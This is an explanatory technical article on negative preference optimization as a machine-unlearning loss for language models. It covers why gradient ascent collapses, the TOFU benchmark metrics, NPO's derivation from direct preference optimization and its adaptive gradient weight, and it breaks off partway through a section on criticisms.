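# Negative preference optimization: its loss function and the argument that it avoids collapse

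## Gradient ascent unlearning and why it collapses

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a loss function for making a language model forget chosen training examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* as a replacement for gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method and a component of many others. Gradient ascent makes models forget, but it also tends to damage them badly. Within a few dozen training steps, a model that used to answer questions fluently may produce nothing but repeated words. NPO multiplies each example's gradient by an extra factor, and the argument for NPO is that this factor slows the damage enough to leave a usable model.

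### The unlearning problem

Language models memorize parts of their training text, and some of that text is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted, and Zhang and colleagues cite this right as one reason to remove such data from trained models.

Machine unlearning starts from a trained model, the reference model π_ref. Its training data consist of a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Unlearning methods are judged against the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining would solve the problem perfectly, but it usually takes too much compute for a large model, so unlearning methods briefly train π_ref further to approximate the retrained model.

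The retrained model will still give a grammatical reply when asked about a person it never read about, most likely a wrong guess. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything therefore fails this standard, and so does one that outputs noise. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead aim to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, whatever a retrained model would do. On their view, pushing the probability of the forgotten answers far below the retrained model's level is not a fault in itself, but damaging the model's other knowledge and abilities is.

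### A loss with no floor

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the question and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(y₁|x) + log π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π_θ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

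Here θ is the model's weights and T is the number of tokens. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36 and its log-likelihood is about −1.02. A single very improbable token makes the whole sum very negative. The KL divergence measures how far apart two models are. It is the average difference between the log-probabilities they assign to outputs drawn from one of them, and it is zero only when the two agree.

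Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent (GA) raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

L_GA(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x)],

where E is the average over the forget set. The idea is that training once descended on these examples, so climbing back up should roughly undo it.

The gradient ascent loss, L_GA, has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from one in a billion to one in ten billion lowers it by the same amount. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the probability can fall either because the model's raw score for the right token goes down or because its scores for other tokens go up. The retrained model gives the forgotten answers some modest probability. Unlearning should stop at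 that level, but L_GA keeps decreasing as the probability falls further.

### Why the steps do not get smaller

The lack of a lower bound on the loss is harmful in gradient ascent because the gradient does not fade. If it did fade, an unbounded loss might do little harm in a training run of ordinary length. The function −log t, for example, decreases without bound, but more and more slowly as t grows.

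Zhang and colleagues show this with a softmax classifier, a model that sorts an input vector x into one of K classes. Each class k has a weight vector θ_k and a score θ_k·x, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Take an example to forget whose label is l, and write p for the probability of that label. Then

log p = θ_l·x − log Σ_k exp(θ_k·x),

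and the gradient of log p with respect to θ_l is (1 − p)x.

While the model still predicts the label confidently, at p = 0.99, the gradient is 0.01x. It grows to 0.5x at p = 0.5 and 0.99x at p = 0.01, then stays close to x as p falls further. A step of size η subtracts η(1 − p)x from θ_l, so once the example has been unlearned, every further step lowers the label's score by about η‖x‖², and the total drop grows linearly with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this linear divergence for logistic regression.

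The gradient therefore grows as the model forgets, and is largest when nothing is left to forget. In ordinary training the gradient has the same size, (1 − p)‖x‖, but p approaches 1, so the updates shrink on their own.

Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in another way. The gradient of log p equals the gradient of p divided by p. They attribute excessive unlearning mainly to this 1/p factor, which they call inverse confidence, because it gives extra weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. In the softmax classifier, the gradient still does not explode, because the gradient of p is p(1 − p)x, and its factor of p cancels the 1/p. The remaining push has a constant size, which is still harmful.

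The final layer of a language model is a classifier of this kind, with the vocabulary as its classes and the network's internal representation of the text so far as x. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if gradient ascent drives the loss of a feedforward network to infinity, the scores grow without limit. If the inputs to the final layer stay bounded, its weights must also grow without limit; otherwise, its gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The theorem assumes that the loss diverges over an endless run, but Garg and colleagues also saw excessive weight growth in finite runs.

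The growth matters mainly because it also affects answers that were not meant to be forgotten. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, and questions about two different novelists produce similar internal representations. Subtracting multiples of one representation from the weights therefore shifts the answers to both questions.

### TOFU and its two scores

Much of the evidence on collapse comes from *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The language model GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, starting from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on these 4,000 pairs. A retrained model therefore takes little compute to produce, since the experimenter only has to fine-tune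 another copy of the base model with some authors left out. The standard tasks, Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10, remove 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, or 2, 10 and 20 authors.

This control limits TOFU to testing whether a model can forget facts it learned in a brief fine-tuning, not facts it absorbed during its original training. Maini and colleagues accepted this limitation deliberately, and the benchmark has remained in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed", and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) used its scores in an audit of 398 unlearned models.

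Forget quality, the score for forgetting, rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question Maini and colleagues prepared a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers built on the same template. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro's primary genre is historical fiction, a wrong one names romance. The truth ratio is

R = (average over the wrong answers a′ of P(a′|q)^(1/|a′|)) / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|),

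where q is the question, ã the paraphrased right answer and |a| the number of tokens in an answer; the exponents stop long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. A model that knows the fact gets a ratio well below 1, and a model with no idea gets one nearer to 1. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

Computing R for every question in the forget set gives one distribution for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test converts the largest gap between the two cumulative curves into a p-value, called the forget quality. Higher is better, because a large p-value means the test does not detect a difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

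Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions, so values from different tasks are not comparable. In the checks Maini and colleagues ran, a model that had forgotten nothing scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on the Forget10 questions but 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the much smaller Forget01 set. The score can also be low when a model has lost too much. A model with random weights also scored about 10⁻¹⁹ on Forget10. But Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may happen to match the retrained model's truth ratios and score well, so they never interpret forget quality alone.

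The other metric, model utility, combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, the overlap of the generated answer with the reference answer, and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions, about the invented authors the model should still know, real authors and world facts. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one low value can pull it down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08. Small differences in utility deserve some suspicion, though a fall to zero does not. *TULIP* (2026) cites an unlearned model that scored 0.690 when the original scored 0.627, which should not happen if the score measured only retained knowledge.

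### What collapse looks like

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs, or passes through the forget set. On Forget05, with batches of 32 questions, that is only about sixty steps. The result was what they named catastrophic collapse: utility quickly dropped to zero, forget quality improved very briefly and then dropped too, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and the answers turned to gibberish.

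The brief rise in forget quality fits a loss with no lower bound. Gradient ascent at first moves the model toward the retrained one, then past it, with nothing to slow it down. Maini and colleagues had already seen the resulting collapse in a Llama-2-7B model. Two epochs into one run, they asked it what was next for an invented author called Raven Marais, and the reply began with a successful series of books and ended by repeating the word "running" over and over. This happened even though the run penalized KL divergence from the original model on the retain set.

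The link between forgetting and general damage can also be measured at each training step. Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the gradient-ascent gradient with the gradient of the prediction loss on other data, which approximates how much each update harms the model's performance on that data. On Forget05 with Llama-2-7B, this harm tracked the forgetting in size and timing, and was worst between steps 20 and 40.

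Gradient ascent also collapses on newer models. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama 3 models the loss on retained data exploded within tens of steps and utility ended at 0.000, so it leaves plain gradient ascent out of its main comparison. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), gradient ascent collapsed on two sizes of Llama 3.2 as successive requests to forget accumulated. The severity varies. With a KL penalty added, Wang and colleagues still got zero utility on Forget05 and Forget10, but on Forget01 their Llama model's utility fell only from 0.63 to 0.54. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports serious but partial damage from the same combination on Llama-3.1-8B, with utilities of 36 to 54% on tasks where the best methods kept more than 70%.

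### Adding a retain loss

Gradient ascent uses no information about what the model should keep. The usual correction is to add the retain loss, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

L_RT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y|x)], averaged over the retain set.

Minimizing L_GA + L_RT lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while keeping that of the retained ones high, which somewhat discourages updates that would damage the weights both depend on. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to the retain set did better than those without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that L_RT also preserves sentence templates, so the model gives wrong facts in well-formed sentences, much as a retrained model would.

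However, the retain loss has little gradient at the start, because the model already predicts the retained answers well, and its gradient grows only as the model is damaged. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength however improbable the forgotten answers become. Yin and colleagues note that nothing in the combined loss guarantees a balance at any particular level of forgetting. In their experiments, the combination kept a utility of 0.47 on a 1-billion-parameter model, but general ability collapsed on an 8-billion-parameter one. Garg and colleagues found that weights still grew excessively with the retain loss in place.

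### Why not just stop early?

If gradient ascent brings the model close to the desired result before it collapses, one could stop training there. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes gradient ascent as typically limited to a few epochs to prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues found that when they controlled the extent of unlearning, plain gradient ascent could do more to remove the targeted knowledge than to harm the rest.

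It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. On Forget01, forget quality peaked at the sixth step, with or without the retain loss, and then fell drastically. On Forget05 and Forget10 it never reached 0.05, so no stopping point would have been good enough. Zhang and colleagues could find no pattern in the best stopping time across cases. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) found similar problems in image classifiers. Gradient ascent on a hard-to-forget set of images either ruined the model or barely changed it, and even forgetting ten random images required the right learning rate and stopping time.

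On TOFU, one can find the peak in forget quality afterwards, but this isn't possible in real use, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to avoid training. A stopping rule therefore has to rely on something else. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces a rule for a different unlearning method that compares the scores of the answer tokens with those of competing tokens. The rule halted training after about 80 steps on TOFU, and after 69 and 40 on the News and Books parts of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark. On TOFU, the stopping step varied little between random seeds. A good signal can apparently show when to stop, but a fixed step count that suits one task may be double what another needs.

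Even well-timed early stopping applies one stopping point to the entire forget set. A model loses some answers sooner than others, so if one is gone after five steps, gradient ascent keeps pushing down its probability at full strength until the slowest answer is gone too. NPO instead fades out the push on each example as that example's probability falls.

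## Deriving the loss from direct preference optimization

The fading comes from a logistic function that Zhang and colleagues took from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on human judgements of which of two answers is better. NPO is the DPO loss without the term for the better answer. DPO's derivation is exact under its assumptions, but the step from DPO to NPO is not exact.

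### From rewards to pairs of answers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the most successful way to train models on such judgements. That approach fits a reward function r(x, y), a score for how good answer y is as a reply to question x. It then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving far from where it began. For each question, the model should maximize

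E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over answers drawn from π_θ, and the positive constant β sets the price of divergence. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward function is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over answers from π_θ, so the two terms combine into

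E[r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*),

where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The KL divergence is the only term on the right-hand side that depends on θ, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π_θ equals π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then divided by a normalizing constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so finding it takes a great deal of computation.

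Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Direct preference optimization models human preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%; if y_w's reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. Both answers reply to the same question x, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction.

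Write R for the log-ratio log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the change in an answer's log-likelihood since training began (not to be confused with TOFU's truth ratio). The predicted probability of the observed choice is then σ(βR_w − βR_l), and fitting it by maximum likelihood means minimizing

L_DPO = −(1/β) E[log σ(βR_w − βR_l)],

averaged over the pairs in the data. Rafailov and colleagues omit the factor 1/β, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum. The loss has no explicit KL term. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, put it, the constraint enters implicitly, through π_ref.

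### Leaving out the preferred answer

A forget set contains no pairs, only questions with an answer that the model should stop giving. Zhang and colleagues treat that answer as y_l, delete the term for y_w and double the constant in front:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−βR)],

where the average is now over the forget set. They also write the loss without the logistic function. By definition σ(−βR) = 1/(1 + e^(βR)), so −log σ(−βR) = log(1 + e^(βR)). Since R is the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref, e^(βR) is that ratio raised to the power β, and

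L_NPO = (2/β) E[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)].

The 1 inside the logarithm keeps this loss from falling below zero and distinguishes it from gradient ascent. Without the 1, the expression would reduce to 2E[R], which is twice the gradient ascent loss plus a constant.

The factor of 2 makes the first gradient of the NPO loss equal to that of gradient ascent, whatever the value of β. Without this factor, the loss on each example is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βR)), and its derivative with respect to R is σ(βR). Unlearning begins with π_θ = π_ref, so R = 0 and the derivative is 1/2 for every example. The derivative of the gradient ascent loss is 1, which is twice as large.

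Zhang and colleagues used the optimizer AdamW, which they note is insensitive to the overall scale of a loss, so this constant hardly matters in practice when NPO is the only loss. When training also includes a retain loss, the constant helps set the weight of forgetting relative to retention.

### A worked example

One TOFU question asks for Carmen Montenegro's primary genre. Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the true answer, historical fiction, and 0.001 to the reply "I don't know". DPO needs a preferred answer, and Zhang and colleagues used replies like this when they tested DPO for unlearning, with β = 0.1. The table gives both losses for this question at the start and in three possible later states.

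| Probability of the true answer | Probability of "I don't know" | R_l | R_w | DPO loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 13.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.30 | 5.85 | 13.86 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 2.30 | 4.06 | 9.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | −4.61 | 6.93 | 9.78 |

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the DPO loss is −10 log 0.5 = 6.93 and the NPO loss is twice that. When the true answer has become a hundred times less likely, its log-ratio is log 0.01 = −4.61, and the NPO loss is 20 log(1 + 0.01^0.1) = 9.78. If "I don't know" has also become ten times more likely, the DPO loss is 10 log(1 + e^(−0.1 × (2.30 + 4.61))) = 4.06.

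In the last row, both answers have become a hundred times less likely, as could happen in a model that is starting to produce gibberish. The DPO loss is back at its starting value, because the gap between the two log-ratios is zero again. The NPO loss is as low as it was when the model had moved toward a sensible reply, because it doesn't depend on where the lost probability went.

DPO protects only partially here. If "I don't know" became ten times less likely while the true answer became a hundred times less likely, the DPO loss would still fall to 5.85.

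### The normalizing constant no longer cancels

Z(x) cancels in DPO because it appears in both rewards and the loss uses only their difference. With a single answer, it doesn't cancel. The reward of the forgotten answer is βR + β log Z(x), so a logistic model of whether that answer is undesirable would use σ(−βR − β log Z(x)). NPO omits the β log Z(x) term and uses σ(−βR). Keeping the pair in DPO and holding R_w at zero gives the same expression, as if there were a preferred answer whose probability never changed.

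The missing term matters because the absolute level of the rewards cannot be inferred from pairwise choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose only three answers are possible, historical fiction, romance and "I don't know", with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards −1, 0 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer romance to historical fiction 73% of the time. Adding 3 to all three rewards changes neither that figure nor π*, but it lowers σ(−r), the probability that historical fiction is undesirable when judged alone, from 0.73 to 0.12. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for logistic value functions with a fixed reference point.

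NPO fixes the reward's zero point by convention. Among all the rewards that imply the same choices, it uses βR, the one for which Z(x) = 1. Zero on this scale corresponds to β log Z(x) on the original scale, which is a kind of average of the rewards under the reference model that gives extra weight to high ones. One can therefore read NPO as a Bradley–Terry comparison between the forgotten answer and an imaginary answer of roughly average quality.

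This reading is coherent, but it does not describe any data, since nobody compared the forgotten answer with an average one. There may also be no real answer with a log-ratio of zero. In the three-answer example, the log-ratio under π* is −0.62 for historical fiction and 0.38 for both romance and "I don't know". Wang and colleagues fairly describe NPO as separating out the dispreferred part of DPO and using it "heuristically" as an unlearning objective.

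The deletion also changes what the loss fits. DPO maximizes the likelihood of choices that people made. When people disagree, the loss can reach its minimum at a finite gap. For example, if 80% prefer y_w, the best value of βR_w − βR_l is log 4, or about 1.39. In NPO every example has the same label, undesirable, so the loss has no such minimum, just as in DPO when all judgements about a pair agree. The NPO loss keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches zero, even once that probability is below the retrained model's.

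### No replacement answer

NPO also doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. The softmax function determines which tokens gain the probability that the forgotten answer loses. The derivative of log p_l with respect to the score of another token k is −p_k, so a step that lowers log p_l raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, and the most likely alternatives gain the most.

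Early in unlearning, the most likely alternative to "historical fiction" may well be another genre, which is the kind of wrong answer a retrained model would give. Later, the most likely alternative depends on how the updates have changed the rest of the model.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes NPO as telling a model what to avoid "without specifying a preferred alternative". But it also reports that a probing method gave positive scores across checkpoints of NPO training on Forget05, with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The paper takes these scores as evidence that the training shapes a stable target, though the target could be stable without being good.

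When Zhang and colleagues used "I don't know" as the preferred answer in DPO, the models tended to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions too. If the aim is to match the retrained model, omitting the preferred answer may be better than using a refusal.

### A justification without a second answer

The deletion leaves a logistic loss, the kind used to train a classifier with two labels, except that here every example is labeled "undesirable". The classifier's score is βR. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that, without the weighting the logistic function supplies, a naive version of DPO that raised the likelihood of preferred answers and lowered that of dispreferred ones could make the model degenerate.

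Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, offer a justification that suits this single-label loss better. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to two models instead of two answers, and ask how likely it is that a given answer came from π_θ and not from some other model. If the other model is π_ref, the probability is σ(βR). With β = 1 and equal prior odds, this is simply Bayes' rule:

σ(R) = π_θ(y|x) / (π_θ(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)).

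The probability is one half at the start, and unlearning should reduce it. No unknown Z(x) arises, because both models are already probability distributions.

There is a slip in how Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a loss. They treat minimizing log σ(βR) as equivalent to minimizing −log(1 − σ(βR)). Both push R down, but they behave very differently as it falls:

- The derivative of log σ(βR) with respect to R is β(1 − σ(βR)), which rises from β/2 toward β as the answer becomes less likely. This loss has no lower bound and ends up behaving like gradient ascent.
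- The derivative of −log(1 − σ(βR)) is βσ(βR), which falls from β/2 toward zero. This is the NPO loss without its factor 2/β.

Comparing two models therefore justifies the quantity σ(βR), but the fading also requires treating "not from π_θ" as the correct label and maximizing its log-likelihood, as in ordinary classification. The second model in the comparison does not have to be the starting model. The final loss in *CALIBURN* has the fading form, but it works token by token and replaces π_ref with one minus the model's current probability for the token.

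### KTO and distributional dispreference optimization

Two other methods from early 2024 have a similar form and put something other than zero in the place of the missing answer.

KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimization, trains a model on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With its weighting constant set to 1, the loss for an undesirable answer is

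1 − σ(β(z₀ − R)), where z₀ = KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The baseline z₀ is the average log-ratio of the answers that the model currently gives, so KTO measures an answer against the model's typical output. For their comparison with NPO, Zhang and colleagues used a variant with a logarithm,

L_KTO = −(2/β) E[log σ(z_ref − βR)],

where z_ref is β times the average KL divergence on the forget set's questions. Setting z_ref to zero gives NPO.

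The baseline z₀ is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so it makes the loss on undesirable answers level off sooner, and this effect grows as the whole model drifts further. With β = 0.1, R = −10 and a KL divergence of 20, the gradient on the example is 9% as large as under gradient ascent, compared with 54% under NPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not pass gradients through z₀, so it only controls this levelling off.

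The baseline is hard to measure because sampling answers from the model is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each question in a batch with the answer to a different question, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. They say z₀ can be set to zero when the reference model has just been fine-tuned on the same desirable answers, because the estimated divergence then soon approaches zero. That condition does not carry over to unlearning, where the model must move away from π_ref on the forget set's questions to succeed.

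The evidence on whether omitting the baseline hurts NPO is mixed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀ while aligning a chat model, its score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing σ with log σ, the other change that separates KTO from NPO, lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points, respectively.

Those runs also trained on desirable answers and measured general ability, so they are weak evidence about unlearning. The logarithm should have a smaller effect in unlearning, because R is negative for an answer being forgotten. When R is negative and the baseline is zero, the slopes of the two versions differ by at most a factor of two. They differ widely only for answers that have become much more likely since training began.

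In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Forget05, the NPO variants passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, while KTO did not, with or without a retain loss. But they estimated KTO's baseline from the log-ratios of "I don't know" replies, a crude substitute for the model's typical output, so KTO might have scored higher with a better estimate.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) introduced distributional dispreference optimization in *Negating Negatives*. They wanted to make models less harmful using only answers that people had marked as bad, because they had found a good deal of toxic text among the supposedly preferred answers in safety data. They write down E[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)], which is the NPO loss without the factor 2/β, and immediately reject it, saying it "faces catastrophic unlearning".

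Duan and colleagues dismissed this loss at about the same time that Zhang and colleagues proposed it as a way to avoid collapse. They reported no experiment to support the dismissal, and their ten baselines include gradient ascent and several versions of DPO but not this loss. The objection they cite applies to minimizing the probability of bad answers in general, so it does not address how this loss differs from gradient ascent.

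Their own method fills the empty slot with answers that the model generates itself. In their experiments, which used the original model as the reference throughout, the loss is

−E[log σ((β/K) Σ_i R(y_i) − αR(y_l))],

where y₁ to y_K are K = 11 sampled answers and α and β are both 0.1. The sum resembles KTO's baseline, but here gradients do pass through it, so training raises the likelihood of the sampled answers while lowering that of the bad one. The model gets something to say instead, at the price of generating and storing the samples.

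This works for harmful replies because one can steer the samples toward acceptable answers, as Duan and colleagues did by adding moral instructions to the prompts. It works less well for unlearning, because a model that has memorized Carmen Montenegro's genre will mostly generate "historical fiction" when asked about it, and the loss would then reward the fact it is supposed to remove.

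## The gradient weight that shrinks as an example is forgotten

A loss affects training only through its gradient. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example's contribution multiplied by a gradient weight, W, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the example's answer becomes less likely. Most of the case for NPO and the main criticisms of it depend on this weight.

### Differentiating the loss

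For a single question and answer, the NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + e^(βR)), where R is the log-ratio, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The model's parameters θ affect the loss only through R, so the chain rule gives

∇_θ L_NPO = (dL_NPO/dR) ∇_θ R.

The derivative of log(1 + e^(βR)) with respect to R is βe^(βR)/(1 + e^(βR)), which equals βσ(βR). Multiplying by 2/β leaves 2σ(βR). The reference model stays fixed during unlearning, so log π_ref has no gradient, and ∇_θ R is simply ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), the gradient that gradient ascent uses. Averaging over the forget set gives

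∇_θ L_NPO = E[W ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)], with W = 2σ(βR) = 2π_θ^β/(π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

The last expression comes from writing e^(βR) as (π_θ/π_ref)^β. Zhang and colleagues call W an adaptive smoothing weight. W is always positive, so each example's NPO update points in the same direction as its gradient ascent update and differs only in size. The average update over a batch can still point in a different direction, because W varies between examples.

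### How fast the weight falls

At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so R = 0 and W = 1. As the answer becomes less likely, R goes negative and W falls toward 0. Once βR is well below zero, W is roughly 2e^(βR), so with β = 0.1 every further drop of 10 in R divides W by about 2.7.

The table shows W at β = 0.1. The last two columns convert R into the average factor by which each token's probability has changed.

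| R | π_θ/π_ref | W | Factor per token, 20-token answer | Factor per token, 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 22,000 | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| −20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| −50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| −100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00009 | 0.007 | 0.37 |

If an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, perhaps because of updates on other examples, W rises above 1 and NPO takes a larger step than gradient ascent would. W can approach 2, but it stays well below that for an answer the model already knew well. The answer's probability cannot exceed 1, so W cannot exceed 2/(1 + π_ref^β), which is 1.03 for an answer that started at a probability of 0.5.

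NPO's push grows before it shrinks, even though the weight W falls throughout. In the softmax classifier, gradient ascent's push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the label to be forgotten, so NPO's is proportional to W(1 − p). If p starts at 0.99 and β = 0.1, this product grows from 0.01 to a peak of about 0.81 when p is near 0.05. It then falls to 0.18 by the time p is one in ten billion, compared with 1 for gradient ascent.

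### Why answer length matters

W reaches one half when e^(βR) = 1/3, or R = −(log 3)/β. With β = 0.1, this happens when the answer's log-likelihood has fallen by 10.99 nats (units of natural logarithm, where losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7). R is a sum over the answer's tokens, so a longer answer reaches this total with a smaller average fall per token. The average is 0.55 nats for a 20-token answer, and a token with that average fall keeps 58% of its original probability. For a 100-token answer, the average is 0.11 nats, and such a token keeps 90%.

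The effect is extreme for longer texts. Yang and colleagues' experiments on the Harry Potter books used training samples of 2,048 tokens. With a summed log-likelihood and β = 0.1, W on such a sample would halve once the average token had lost about 0.5% of its probability.

A single W also applies to the whole answer, regardless of which tokens became less likely. Suppose one token in a 100-token answer reveals the fact to be forgotten. W would be about one half if every token had lost 10% of its probability, which would leave the fact almost intact, or if only the revealing token had changed and become 59,000 times less likely.

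### The weight in actual runs

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues tracked the average W on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B and saw it drop rapidly from 1 to 0. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports that in a similar run, W was close to zero shortly after the first epoch (about 13 steps). From then on, the loss and the extraction strength hardly changed. Extraction strength is high when the model needs only a little of an answer to complete the rest word for word.

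The same work concludes that W acts as early stopping and may stop unlearning too early. With a KL penalty added to protect retained knowledge, NPO cut extraction strength on the forgotten answers from 0.77 to 0.09. Gradient ascent cut it to zero, but also cut extraction strength on the retained answers to zero. The KL penalty may also have limited forgetting, so W may not account for all of the remaining 0.09.

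W differs between examples, unlike a fixed stopping point. If one answer's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats and another's by only 2, their weights at β = 0.1 are 0.013 and 0.90, so the update comes almost entirely from the second answer, which the model still has to forget.

Wang and colleagues checked whether this selectivity helps. At steps 5, 10 and 15, they compared each example's weight with how much its gradient-ascent gradient would harm the model's performance on other data. Examples that would do little harm tended to get larger weights. A likely reason is that an example with a large gradient changes the model a lot, so its answer quickly becomes improbable and its weight drops.

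The match was imperfect. The examples with large weights also tended to contribute less to forgetting, and some that the model could have forgotten with little harm got small weights. Among examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the more harmful ones sometimes got larger weights. The formula does not prevent this because W contains no information about the retain set.

### Near-equal weights at the start

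*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that W works badly in two ways and attributes both to the comparison with π_ref, a problem it calls reference model bias. Three of the four people who introduced NPO co-wrote the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

Fan and colleagues object that in the early steps W is close to 1 for nearly every example, however hard that example is to forget. On Forget05, the weights in the first epoch varied a good deal, but most were near 1. NPO therefore begins much like gradient ascent, and they warn that the model can lose utility this way and not regain it when the weights fall later. In their runs, utility dropped more in the early epochs of NPO than in those of SimNPO, the replacement they propose.

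They are right about the weights. The first step is exactly a gradient-ascent step, and with β = 0.1 an answer's log-probability has to fall by 2 nats before W drops to 0.9. It is less clear that this does much harm. Gradient ascent is most useful in its first steps, when it moves the model toward the retrained one, and Wang and colleagues found that it did the most damage on Forget05 between steps 20 and 40. In the similar NPO runs above, the average weight was already near zero by then.

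The utility comparison does not isolate the effect of W either. Fan and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying retain-loss weights of 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. SimNPO also divides its gradient by answer length. Any of these differences could produce a gentler start.

### Short answers and well-memorized answers

Fan and colleagues also argue that NPO distributes unlearning poorly across the forget set. Their two examples concern answer length and memorization.

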